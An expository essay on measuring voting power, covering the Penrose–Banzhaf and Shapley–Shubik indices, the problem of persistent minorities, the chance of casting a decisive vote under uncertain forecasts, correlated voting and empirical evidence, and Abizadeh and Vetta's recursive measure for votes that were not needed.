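# Measuring influence over partly predictable decisions, and when a minority has more of it

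## Voting rules, decisive votes and the problem of the persistent minority

Voting power is the influence that a person, party or state has over what a voting body decides. People have tried to measure it since at least the 1780s. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, feared that each large state's representatives would vote as a bloc in the House of Representatives, giving the large states far too much power over the small ones. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) begins its history of the subject with Martin and shows that later researchers reinvented the same few measures several times, often unaware of earlier work. Much of the literature concerns bodies whose members have unequal votes, such as the Council of the European Union or a shareholders' meeting. Equal votes raise a different problem, which is that some voters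 still lose every time.

*Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) gives an extreme example. A jurisdiction has 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters, each with one equally weighted vote. It holds regular plebiscites on white supremacy, decided by majority rule. Every white voter votes yes and every black voter votes no. They have voted this way for as long as anyone can remember and will continue to do so for as long as anyone can foresee.

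Each black voter seems to have an objection to this arrangement, but it is hard to say exactly what it is. Perhaps it is that black voters never get the result they prefer, or that the resulting policies oppress them. Perhaps it is that the white voters as a group could have defeated the measure, while the black voters as a group could not. These are all serious complaints, but none is about anything that one black voter is less able to do than one white voter, because a single white voter who switched sides would also have changed nothing.

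### Counting decisive votes

A voting rule determines whether a proposal passes for every possible pattern of yes and no votes. Each complete pattern is called a division, and a body of *n* voters has 2ⁿ possible divisions. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) sets out the usual conditions on such a rule: extra yes votes never turn a pass into a failure, a unanimous yes passes the proposal, and a unanimous no defeats it.

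A voter is successful in a division if the outcome goes the way they voted, and decisive if changing their vote alone would change the outcome. Under the conditions just given, every decisive voter is also successful, but a successful voter need not be decisive. The plebiscite, for example, has 2,000,001 successful voters and no decisive ones.

A persistent minority is a group that others repeatedly outvote over a long period. A structural minority is a group whose social position, such as race, language or class, makes its members vote with the losing side more often than not. The black voters in the plebiscite are both, but a group can be one without being the other. A structural minority might still win four votes in ten, and the followers of a small political sect might lose for decades without any shared social position to explain it.

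The best-known measure of individual influence goes back to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who published it in 1946, and to John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who arrived at much the same idea in 1965. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the share of all possible divisions in which a voter is decisive:

PB(*i*) = (number of divisions in which voter *i* is decisive) ÷ 2ⁿ

In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, the political theorist Arash Abizadeh describes a council that decides by majority, where three parties hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of the votes. There are eight possible divisions, or combinations of yes and no votes. The largest party settles the outcome in all of them, so it scores 1 and the other two score 0. The party with 30 percent of the votes therefore has no influence. In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) uses an opening example in which the shares are 48, 37 and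 15 percent. Any two members make a majority, so each is decisive whenever the other two disagree, which happens in half of the divisions. The member with 15 percent scores 1/2, the same as the member with 48 percent.

In Abizadeh's second case, a three-member body passes a proposal only if member 1 and at least one other member vote for it.

| Votes of members 1, 2 and 3 | Outcome | Decisive members |
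|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | passes | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | passes | 1 and 2 |
| yes, no, yes | passes | 1 and 3 |
| yes, no, no | fails | 2 and 3 |
| no, yes, yes | fails | 1 |
| no, yes, no | fails | 1 |
| no, no, yes | fails | 1 |
| no, no, no | fails | none |

Member 1 is decisive in six of the eight divisions and each of the others in two, which gives scores of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

If all divisions are equally likely, these shares are also probabilities. Penrose defined power as the amount by which a person's chance of success, meaning being on the winning side, exceeds one half, and observed that this excess is half the chance of being decisive. Member 1 above is on the winning side in seven divisions of eight, or 1/2 + 3/8. Members 2 and 3 win in five, or 1/2 + 1/8. The two powerless parties in the 60–30–10 council still get their way half the time, by coincidence. This relation has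 encouraged many writers to treat success and influence as one quantity on two scales, but *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) contains a proof that it holds for every voting rule only if every division is equally likely.

The main rival is the Shapley–Shubik index. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, took it from game theory, where it is a player's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. It is also a voter's chance of being decisive when all voters have the same unknown probability of voting yes, and every value of that probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the three-member body with the veto, the index is 2/3 for the member who holds the veto and 1/6 for each of the others.

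### Power from the rule and power from the forecast

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure quantifies a priori power, the influence that follows from the voting rule alone. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *The voting power approach*, defend treating every division of the voters into yes and no as equally likely, as the right starting point for anyone who sets aside all information about the voters, their alliances and the bills before them. Max Albert had objected that ignorance could just as well mean treating every number of yes votes as equally likely. They reply that among 20 voters, a unanimous yes can come about in one way and an even split in 184,756 ways, so it would be irrational to bet on both at the same odds.

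The choice of assumption greatly changes a voter's chance of being decisive. In an electorate of 3,000,001 with equal votes, a voter is decisive when the other 3,000,000 split exactly in half. If each of them tosses a fair coin, this has about a 1 in 2,170 chance of happening. Under Albert's alternative, which produces the same probabilities as the shared leaning behind the Shapley–Shubik index, the chance is 1 in 3,000,001. Yet under either assumption, all voters in the plebiscite, black and white, have the same chance of being decisive.

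People belong to a persistent minority because of how they and everyone else vote, and an a priori measure leaves that information out by construction, as Ingham and Kolodny point out. For some purposes the omission is useful. Felsenthal and Machover note that when governments gave France and Italy equal weight in the Council of the European Union, they equalised the part of each country's influence that comes from the voting rule. They could not make the two countries equally influential in practice and did not mean to, much as equality before the law is a formal equality that does not produce equal attainments. Someone drafting a constitution to outlast the current alliances has good reason to consider the rule alone. But the black voters object to what happens under a rule that already treats them equally, and a measure of the rule alone cannot help assess that objection.

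A posteriori power takes account of how people are likely to vote. *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2005) argues that calculating it requires both the voting rule and a probability for each possible division of the votes. A voter's chance of being decisive is the total probability of the divisions in which that voter is decisive. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the special case in which, with n voters, each division has probability 1/2ⁿ.

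This change does not expose the black voters' disadvantage. The votes in the plebiscite are perfectly predictable, so a single division, with 2,000,001 votes for and 1,000,000 against, has probability 1. If one white voter switches, the measure still passes by 2,000,000 to 1,000,001. If one black voter switches, it passes by a slightly larger margin. Defeating it would take 500,001 white defectors. Every voter in either group therefore has zero probability of being decisive, so by this standard they are all equally powerless.

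One might suspect that the equality arises only because perfect prediction is assumed, which is unrealistic. Ingham and Kolodny answer that it would be bizarre for a member of a persistent minority to have an objection while the result was in some doubt but not once defeat became certain. That seems right, because if the problem with the plebiscite is a lack of individual power, that lack should be present where the minority's position is most hopeless.

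### Power and luck

One response is to accept the result and conclude that the black voters are unlucky but no less powerful than anyone else. The distinction comes from the political philosopher Brian Barry, who asked in 1980 whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote Barry's definitions. Luck is a person's chance of "getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that chance. Power is the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants, and people who can overcome more opposition have more of it. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will get what it wants more often. On Barry's account, that makes Mexico luckier but doesn't give it more power.

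Barry summed this up in the equation "success equals decisiveness plus luck". *Success versus decisiveness* defines luck as the chance of being successful without being decisive, and with that definition the equation holds for any voting rule and any set of probabilities. (Barry's own scale differs slightly. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, observe that Barry's "decisiveness" is Penrose's original measure, which is half the chance of casting a decisive vote.) In the plebiscite, each white voter has a success of 1, a decisiveness of 0 and a luck of 1, while each black voter has 0 for all three, so the difference in their success is entirely due to luck.

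"Luck" is an awkward word for the position of a racial majority that wins every time. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who developed Barry's idea, proposed the term "systematic luck" to deal with this: some people get what they want without having to act because of the way their society is built, and they can count on it. His main example is capitalists, since elected governments look after the economy for reasons of their own. Lukes and Haglund reject the term. They argue that a lottery win is luck, but that a lasting match between one group's interests and what society delivers cannot plausibly be due to chance alone, and that calling it luck treats inequality as if it were outside politics. They add that capitalists constrain politicians by going about their normal business, whether or not they intend to. Dowding (2003), in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, defends the term against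 Barry, who accepted the distinction between power and luck but not Dowding's use of it.

Lukes and Haglund make the stronger case about the word, since a white majority that votes together for generations has a history that includes a good deal of power. Their criticism does not settle the question about individuals, though. Investors as a class can frighten a government by moving their money, but a single white voter in the plebiscite frightens nobody and could not change the result however they voted. It remains unclear in what sense that voter is more powerful than a black neighbour. Abizadeh thinks there is such a sense, and argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) that the majoritarian view of democracy overlooks "the power of numbers", which members of a majority have because others tend to vote as they do. Abizadeh also holds that a vote can help to bring about an outcome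 without being decisive, so a voter with no chance of being decisive may still have influence.

The calculations so far assume either that nothing is known about the voters or that everything is. In both cases, members of the majority and the minority have the same chance of casting a decisive vote. Most real votes fall between these extremes, because past results, party ties and opinion polls allow fairly good forecasts that are sometimes wrong. The chances can then differ even when every vote has the same weight. Under majority rule, a voter is decisive when the *other* voters split evenly, and each voter has a slightly different set of others. The resulting difference in their chances is usually negligible in a body of three million but can be large in a body of five. Ingham and Kolodny construct a five-member case in which a member of the structural minority has more influence, on average,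 than a member of the majority that usually wins.

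## The chance of casting a decisive vote when the result is partly predictable

How much a forecast changes a voter's chance of being decisive depends on how it enters the calculation. In the simplest model, *n* other people vote, *n* is even, and each of them independently votes yes with the same known probability *p*. One more voter is decisive if these *n* people split evenly. There are *n*! ÷ ((*n*/2)!)² ways to choose the half that votes yes, and each has probability [*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*n*/2). Multiplying the two, and using Stirling's approximation for large factorials, gives:

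chance of a tie ≈ √(2/(π*n*)) × [4*p*(1 − *p*)]^(*n*/2)

The first factor is about 0.8/√*n*. The second is 1 if *p* is exactly one half. For any other *p*, the number in brackets is below 1. Even if it is only slightly below, raising it to the power *n*/2 makes the second factor very small when *n* is large.

| Probability of a yes from each other voter | Chance of a tie among 4 others | Chance of a tie among 1,000,000 others |
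|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.3750 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 0.501 | 0.3750 | 1 in 9,300 |
| 0.505 | 0.3749 | 1 in 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.510 | 0.3747 | 1 in 10⁹⁰ |
| 0.600 | 0.3456 | 1 in 10⁸⁸⁶⁷ |

With a million other voters, each independently voting yes with probability 0.50, the chance of casting a decisive vote is about 0.0008. If that probability rises to 0.51, the chance is practically zero. On a board of five, the same change makes almost no difference.

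The collapse happens because the yes share in a large election is almost certain once *p* is known. Among a million voters, the yes share has a standard deviation of 0.0005, or a twentieth of a percentage point. If *p* is 0.51, a tie is twenty standard deviations from the expected result. Owen and Grofman showed in *To vote or not to vote* that, for an electorate of fixed size, the chance of a tie falls exponentially with the square of the distance between *p* and one half.

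Toby Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023) compares two wildly different results from this model. Banzhaf set *p* at exactly 50 percent and got a chance of roughly 1 in √*n*. The philosopher Jason Brennan set it at 50.5 percent, a plausible share for a close race, and got about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ for an electorate the size of the American one in 2004. Ord points out that events Brennan's figures rule out for the lifetime of the universe have already happened. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with 2,461,708 voters, came down to a single vote in one province.

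A model this sensitive is unusable, because nobody ever knows its input precisely enough. If one analyst puts the yes side at 50.1 percent and another at 51 percent, their estimates of the chance of a tie among a million voters differ by a factor of 10⁸⁶, and no opinion poll could show which of them was right. Brennan's calculation also assumes its own conclusion, because taking for granted that the result will be very near 50.5 percent already rules out a tie.

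### When the forecast itself may be wrong

The remedy is to treat *p* as uncertain. Let *f* be the density of the forecast, so the chance that *p* lies in a narrow interval is the height of *f* there times the interval's width. The chance of a tie is then the average of the earlier formula over all values of *p*, weighted by *f*.

Plotted against *p*, the earlier formula is a spike at one half. Its height is about 0.8/√*n*, its effective width is about 1.25/√*n*, and the area under it is exactly 1/(*n* + 1). For large *n* the spike is so narrow that *f* hardly varies across it, so the average is simply the area of the spike times the height of the forecast at that point:

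chance of a tie ≈ *f*(1/2) ÷ *n*

I. J. Good and L. S. Mayer published this result in 1975, and Chamberlain and Rothschild found it again in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (1981). Myatt complains in *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout* (2012) that most later work on elections neglected it and kept treating *p* as known. If every value of *p* is equally likely, *f* is 1 everywhere and the chance is 1/(*n* + 1), which gave the earlier figure of 1 in 3,000,001.

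Myatt distinguishes between switching a vote and adding one. A voter who switches from no to yes when the others are tied changes the outcome for certain. Turning up instead of staying at home can only break a tie that a coin toss would otherwise have settled, or create one, and in either case it changes the outcome with probability one half. The effect of an added vote is therefore *f*(1/2)/2*n*, half that of a switched one.

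Suppose a forecaster expects the yes side to get 52 percent, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 points. The density at one half is 12.1, and with a million other voters the chance of a tie is 1 in 83,000. If the forecaster were certain of the 52 percent, the chance would be about 1 in 10³⁵¹. If the expected share were 60 percent with the same standard deviation of 2 points, the density at one half would be 0.000074 and the chance of a tie would be 1 in 13 billion, about 160,000 times smaller than with an expected share of 52 percent.

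| Expected yes share | Standard deviation | *f*(1/2) | Chance of a tie among 1,000,000 others | Chance that yes loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2 points | 12.1 | 1 in 83,000 | 16% |
| 60% | 2 points | 0.000074 | 1 in 13 billion | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 52% | 4 points | 8.8 | 1 in 114,000 | 31% |
| 60% | 4 points | 0.44 | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.6% |

The lower half of the table shows how sensitive the second figure is to the assumed standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation has little effect in the close race, but it raises the chance of a tie in the lopsided one nearly six thousandfold. When one side is well ahead, the answer depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a very large error is, and forecasters have the least evidence about errors of that size. This makes it harder to measure the influence of people in a persistent minority, because the votes they take part in are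 lopsided.

Ord found a lower bound on the chance of a decisive vote that doesn't depend on choosing a particular curve. It assumes only that the forecast for the vote share has a single peak. At least one side of the 50 percent mark then doesn't contain the peak, and on that side the probabilities never fall as one moves from the edge towards the centre. A tie is therefore at least as likely as the average result on that side. The side has *n*/2 possible results, and their total probability is at least the underdog's chance of winning. So the chance of a tie is at least twice the underdog's chance divided by *n*. If the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, the chance of a tie is at least 1/(5*n*), and if the underdog has a 1 percent chance, it is at least 1/(50*n*).

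In 2020 the philosopher Zach Barnett derived a higher minimum probability from stronger assumptions. In Liron and Enoch's account of the argument, each candidate has at least a 10 percent chance of winning, and if the favourite fails to win, there is at least a 50 percent chance that the margin is within ten points. The favourite's vote share therefore has at least a 5 percent chance of falling between 45 and 50 percent. If closer results in that range are also more likely, the chance of a tie is at least 1/*n*.

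These floors can be very low where one side is almost certain to win. When the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed Ord's proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), some readers took it to mean that the chance is never below 1/*n*. Gelman answered that 15 to 20 million Californians would vote in that year's presidential election and that the chance of a tie in the state was far less than 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with Ord's proof, because the floor falls with the underdog's chance of winning, and the Republican candidate had almost no chance in California. In the white supremacy plebiscite, the underdog has no chance, so the floor is zero.

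### Votes that move together

An uncertain *p* makes votes correlated even if the voters never communicate. If the first thousand ballots are mostly yes, *p* is probably high, so the next ballot will probably be yes too. The correlation coefficient is 0 for two independent votes and 1 for two votes that always agree. In this model it equals the variance of *p* divided by *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of *p*. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the correlation between any two votes is 1/3.

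Very small correlations matter in large electorates. If a forecast is centred on exactly 50 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, the correlation between any two voters is only 0.0016, too small to detect by watching a few of them. Yet among a million voters, it cuts the chance of a tie from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 50,000.

In a three-member body, for example, a member is decisive under majority rule when the other two disagree. If each of those two votes yes with probability *p* and the correlation between their votes is *c*, the probability that they disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). With *p* at one half and no correlation, this equals the Penrose–Banzhaf score of 1/2. Raising *p* to 0.7 lowers the probability to 0.42, and adding a correlation of 0.5 halves it to 0.21. Negative correlation raises the probability. If the other two members each vote yes half the time and always disagree,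 *c* is −1 and the third member is always decisive.

Serguei Kaniovski, an economist, worked out the error of the Penrose–Banzhaf measure in 2008 for votes that are neither evenly balanced between yes and no nor independent. Klößner and Schmidtchen (2013), in *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters*, call the bias that Kaniovski identified substantial. For bodies larger than three, its size depends on more than the correlation between pairs. A method due to the statistician R. R. Bahadur builds up the probability of each division from every voter's own probability, then the correlations between pairs, then those among trios, and so on. If *p* is one half, every pair has correlation *c*, and there are no dependencies beyond pairs, the chance that *n* others tie is

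Penrose–Banzhaf score × (1 − *cn*/2)

for values of *c* from 0 up to 2/*n*. In a body of five the score is 0.375, so a correlation of 1/3 lowers the true chance to 0.125. But the model in which every *p* is equally likely also has a correlation of 1/3 between each pair, and there the chance is 0.2. Someone who knows how often each pair of members agrees still does not know how often each member is decisive.

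Kaniovski and Das (2015), in *Measuring voting power in games with correlated votes using Bahadur's parametrisation*, used this method to simulate every possible voting rule for bodies of up to six members. Both standard measures tended to overstate a voter's chance of being decisive when votes were positively correlated. The Shapley–Shubik index was usually more accurate than the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, and the same was true for the Council of Ministers of the European Union. This is to be expected, because the Shapley–Shubik index has a positive correlation built into it. They recommend the Penrose–Banzhaf measure for designing an assembly and the Shapley–Shubik index for studying one already in operation.

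Votes can be correlated even when voters don't imitate one another, make deals or share loyalties. Klößner and Schmidtchen place voters, the proposal and the status quo at random points in a space of possible policies, and each voter independently backs whichever of the two options is nearer. The votes are still correlated, because some proposals are so far from where most voters stand that nearly everyone rejects them. As the correlation rises, members are typically on the winning side more often and decisive less often. Even a member whose vote can never change the result is on the winning side more than half the time. A member's success can therefore rise while its influence falls, which cannot happen when all divisions are equally likely.

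The chance of being decisive also depends on how widely a leaning is shared. Le Breton, Lepelley and Smaoui (2016), in *Correlation, Partitioning and the Probability of Casting a Decisive Vote under the Majority Rule*, divide an electorate of *N* people into independent groups, each with its own uncertain *p*, every value of which is equally likely. If the whole electorate consists of couples, the chance is about 0.69/√*N*, slightly below the 0.80/√*N* for independent individuals. Larger households or workplaces lower the constant further, but the chance remains proportional to 1/√*N* as long as the groups stay small as the electorate grows. If there are instead a fixed number of large groups, such as regions or religious communities, the chance falls to the order of 1/*N*, which is much smaller in a national vote.

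### Testing the square root on election returns

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure assumes that votes are independent and evenly balanced. If they are, larger electorates should produce closer results in percentage terms, with typical margins proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this on the presidential vote in every American state from 1960 to 2000 by fitting a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. The best-fitting power was −0.16, whereas independent voting implies −0.5 and no relation between size and closeness implies 0.

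They repeated the exercise for both chambers of American state legislatures, for the US House from 1896 to 1992, for the US Senate, and for European national elections from 1950 to 1998. They left out contests in which the loser got less than 10 percent. All the fitted powers were closer to 0 than to −0.5. The combined data suggest a power of around −0.1, which makes the chance of casting a decisive vote roughly proportional to 1/*n*^0.9. Mulligan and Hunter, in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, counted actual one-vote margins instead and also found them rarer in larger elections, except among the smallest American contests.

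Gelman, Katz and Bafumi also took the presidential vote in each of the 435 congressional districts, shifted each year's figures so that the national result was a tie, and randomly grouped the districts into imaginary states. This removed every national, regional and state swing but kept the differences between individual districts. The fitted power became −0.494, close to the −0.5 that the square-root rule predicts. The rule therefore works when districts vote independently of their neighbours, but it fails in the United States because opinion there moves across whole states and regions at once.

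Gelman and colleagues show that the calculation changes very little when it allows for the recounts and lawsuits that follow a one-vote margin. Suppose a candidate's chance of winning after any disputes rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a range of a thousand possible vote totals. One more vote then raises that chance by a thousandth, but it does so at a thousand different totals. If the forecast makes these totals about equally likely, the two effects cancel, and the chance of casting a decisive vote is the same as with a perfect count.

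The dispute over the square root affects how votes should be weighted in councils whose members represent populations of different sizes. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If a state's weight in choosing the president were proportional to its number of voters, the square-root rule would make a Californian about six times as powerful as a Vermonter. Penrose used this reasoning to conclude that a nation of 400 million should have only ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million. If the chance of being decisive within a state is instead proportional to 1/*n*, the Californian has no such advantage and weights proportional to population are fair. Kirsch and Langner (2018), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, reach a matching result by a different method. They give each country's voters a shared leaning that varies from one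 proposal to the next, look for the weights that keep the council closest to the popular vote, and find that the square root is right only if that leaning is always exactly zero.

Felsenthal and Machover reply to this kind of evidence that the a priori measure describes a constitution rather than an election. Kaniovski and Leech (2007) report in *A Behavioural Power Index* that the two defend treating all divisions as equally likely partly because we don't know how people will vote, and partly because it gives each voter the greatest possible freedom of choice, which suits a benchmark for designing institutions. Dennis Leech had made this second point in terms of rights, arguing that every voter is entitled to choose either way, so every combination of choices should count. On this view, a record of past margins is not evidence against the measure, because the measure was not meant to predict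 results.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi accept that weights should follow from general features of a system and not from temporary political conditions. They note that nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes to make up for being far from the national median. But they object that treating all voters alike does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. Many models treat voters alike while allowing neighbours to vote alike, and depending on the details they yield 1/√*n*, 1/*n* or anything in between. They think a rule for general use should at least be right on average.

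The defence works for the claim that a party with 30 percent of the votes has no formal power beside one with 60, which is true however anybody votes, but not for the advice to weight countries by the square root of their populations. That advice depends on how much closer large elections are than small ones, which reflection on voters' rights alone cannot settle. *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which participants traded votes in supervised chat rooms, and two of the standard indices matched the power the participants turned out to have. This result doesn't support the advice either, because the experimenters deliberately removed most other political forces, including the kind that make real electorates swing together.

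### Presidential elections

In estimates for actual presidential elections, a vote is decisive if the voter's state is tied and the state's electoral votes are enough to change the national result. Both conditions have to hold in the same election, which lowers the chance of a decisive vote in one-sided states. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi note that if the country is close enough for Utah to matter, Utah will almost certainly be voting heavily Republican.

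Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) calculated this chance in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, using state-by-state forecasts based on the latest polls a week before the 2008 election. For each state, they estimated how likely a tie was among the simulated elections in which that state could tip the national result. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and less than 1 in 100 billion in the District of Columbia. Since 131 million people voted, the average is about twice 1/*n*, far from both Banzhaf's estimate and Brennan's.

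Pierre-Antoine Kremp repeated the calculation with a forecast for 2016. The highest chance of casting a decisive vote that year was about 1 in 1 million, in New Hampshire and Colorado, ten times the highest chance in 2008. The rules had not changed, so the difference came from how close people expected the race to be.

A state's size made much less difference to its voters' chance of being decisive. Gelman, King and Boscardin, in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, estimated that chance for presidential elections back to the middle of the twentieth century, using information available about two months before each vote. They found only a weak relation between the two. Voters in the smallest states had a slightly higher chance on average, because every state gets at least three electoral votes.

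By this measure, safe seats reduce the influence of the local majority as well as the persistent minority. In the District of Columbia, Republicans always lose and Democrats always win, but voters in both parties have almost no chance of casting a decisive vote. The people who gain influence are those who live where neither side is sure of winning.

### Nine judges

In *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gelman (2003) models votes in committees and legislatures as coin flips, the assumption behind the a priori measure, but warns that this is inappropriate for large electorates. Under that model, each member of a nine-person body with equal votes has a 0.273 chance of being decisive, which is the chance that the other eight split four to four.

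Kaniovski and Leech compared that number with the record of the United States Supreme Court. They chose one bench, meaning a fixed set of nine justices, from each of three eras, and counted a vote for the party that brought the case as a yes. For each justice, they calculated how often changing their vote would have changed the result, separately for cases in which the justice voted yes and cases in which the justice voted no. The score is the average of the two, so a justice's habit of voting one way does not affect it.

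| | Warren era | Burger era | Rehnquist era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 416 | 1,110 | 683 |
| Share of the 512 possible divisions that occurred | 9.4% | 31.6% | 21.5% |
| Average correlation between two justices | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Lowest and highest chance of being decisive | 0.009–0.063 | 0.059–0.106 | 0.070–0.142 |
| Average chance of being decisive | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.101 |

All 27 scores are below 0.273, and the averages range from about an eighth to a little over a third of that figure. Kaniovski and Leech also used a measure devised by the sociologist James Coleman to calculate how many independent voters, each equally likely to vote yes or no, would make the yes share vary as much as it did on each bench of nine justices. The results were 1.5, 2.2 and 1.8.

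If every value of a shared *p* were equally likely, each justice would have a 1/9 (0.111) chance of casting a decisive vote, which is also the Shapley–Shubik index for nine equal votes. This is close to the averages for the two later benches, as expected from Kaniovski and Das's simulations, but more than three times the average for the Warren bench.

Some of the agreement may come from the Court's choice of cases. Kaniovski and Leech found more unanimous decisions for the party bringing the case than against it, and suspect that the Court favours petitions with a reasonable chance of success. They also assume that each justice votes sincerely, and they leave out cases that raised several legal issues. The scores describe how these benches decided these cases, and different cases might have produced more five-to-four splits.

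In the record, however, people with equal votes have unequal scores, which none of the models with a single shared *p* can produce. On the Warren bench, the highest score is seven times the lowest. In those models, everyone faces the same set of possibilities among the others, whichever side they favour. Real colleagues differ in whom they tend to agree with, so each justice faces a different set of possibilities among the other eight.

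The scores are also low because the measure counts a vote only if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. Unanimity was the most common result on the Warren and Rehnquist Courts, and no single justice could have changed a nine-to-nothing decision. Such cases add nothing to any justice's chance of being decisive, although the nine votes together settled them.

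## Partial credit for votes that were not needed

A measure that counts only decisive votes gives every justice a score of 0 for a unanimous decision, and Abizadeh thinks this rests on a mistake about causation. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* uses the example of the three-member body in which member 1 has a veto. If all three vote no, no member is decisive, because the other two no votes would still defeat the proposal if member 1 switched to yes, and member 1's veto would still defeat it if either of the others switched. Yet only their votes cause the proposal to fail.

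The argument is easiest to follow when three people decide by majority and all vote yes:

1. No voter is decisive, because the proposal would still have passed by two votes to one if any of them had voted no.
2. The votes nevertheless caused the proposal to pass. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning that more causes were at work than it needed, but that does not make it an outcome without causes.
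3. The three votes are alike, so if together they caused the outcome, each of them helped to cause it.
4. A voter who helps to cause an outcome exercises some power over it.
5. A voter can therefore exercise power without being decisive, and a measure that counts only decisive votes leaves some power out.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. To support the third, Abizadeh imagines two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Neither is decisive, since the other's bullet would have killed the victim anyway, but it seems absurd to conclude that neither played a part in the killing. The philosophers David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer differ on such symmetrical cases. Lewis, who analysed causes as events that make a difference, thought common sense gives no firm verdict on them, while Schaffer has argued that each of the redundant events is a cause.

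The comparison is not exact, because one bullet can kill but one vote out of three cannot pass anything. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, uses a closer one, in which three assassins push a car over a cliff with the victim tied up in the boot. Any two of them are strong enough to do it, but one is not, so no single push is necessary or sufficient. Abizadeh applies a test from legal theory, which counts an action as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any two of the pushes were sufficient together, and neither would have been without the other, so all three pushes count as causes.

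A looser test of causation can easily count too many things as causes. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) discusses an example by the philosopher Jonathan Livengood, in which a Republican wins an overwhelmingly Republican district. Jack, who usually votes Republican, and Jill, who usually votes Democrat, both stay at home. If enough Republicans had switched sides, either of them could have elected the Democrat by turning out, so under a naive causal model both are causes of the landslide. Abizadeh's approach avoids this result by giving credit only to people who voted for the winning side.

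### The recursive measure

Saying that redundant votes have some effect does not tell us how much. Abizadeh and the mathematician Adrian Vetta answer with the recursive measure, which gives each voter an efficacy score in every division:

- 1 if the voter is decisive;
- 0 if the voter is on the losing side;
- otherwise, the average of the voter's scores in all the divisions that result from switching one winning vote without changing the outcome.

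Under the third rule, a voter's score in a division depends on their scores in divisions with smaller winning sides. Those scores may depend on divisions with still smaller winning sides, until the voter is either decisive or on the losing side. A voter's power is their expected efficacy, which is the average of these scores over all divisions, weighted by how likely each division is. For a priori power, every division has the same weight of 1/2ⁿ.

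When everyone has one vote and a simple majority decides, the scores follow a simple formula. Let *q* be the number of votes needed to win and *m* the number of votes on the winning side. If *m* equals *q*, every winner is decisive and scores 1. If *m* is larger, there are *m* winning votes to switch. One of them is the voter's own, and switching it puts the voter on the losing side with a score of 0. Each of the other *m* − 1 switches leaves the voter on a winning side of *m* − 1 people. Writing *e*(*m*) for the score,

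*e*(*m*) = ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *e*(*m* − 1)

Repeating this down to *e*(*q*) = 1, all the intermediate terms cancel and leave

*e*(*m*) = *q*/*m*

With five voters, each voter on the winning side scores 1 in a 3–2 vote, 3/4 in a 4–1 vote and 3/5 in a 5–0 vote. In a 3–0 vote, each of the three scores 2/3, and in a 9–0 Supreme Court decision, each justice scores 5/9.

Abizadeh and Vetta also interpret the measure as a random walk. The walk starts from the actual division. At each step, one winning vote is chosen at random from those that can switch without changing the outcome, and it is switched. The walk stops when the voter in question becomes decisive or ends up on the losing side, and the efficacy score is the probability that the voter ends up decisive. In a 3–0 vote, there is a 2/3 chance that one of the other two voters is switched first, which makes both remaining winners decisive, so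 the voter's score is 2/3.

The calculation takes more steps when members have unequal votes. Abizadeh and Vetta give an example in which A, B, C and D have 5, 4, 3 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 8 to pass. Suppose A, B and C vote yes. B is not decisive, because A and C have 8 votes between them. If A switches, the proposal fails, so that switch does not count. If B switches, B is on the losing side and scores 0. If C switches, A and B still pass the proposal, and B is now decisive and scores 1. The average of 0 and 1 is 1/2. If all four vote yes, any one of them can switch without changing the outcome. B scores 1 if A switches, 0 if B does, 1 if C does and 1/2 if D does, which averages 5/8.

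| Members voting yes | Outcome | B's efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | passes | 1 |
| A, B, D | passes | 1 |
| B, C, D | passes | 1 |
| A, B, C | passes | 1/2 |
| A, B, C, D | passes | 5/8 |
| A | fails | 1 |
| A, D | fails | 1 |
| C, D | fails | 1 |
| C | fails | 1/2 |
| D | fails | 2/3 |
| nobody | fails | 13/24 |

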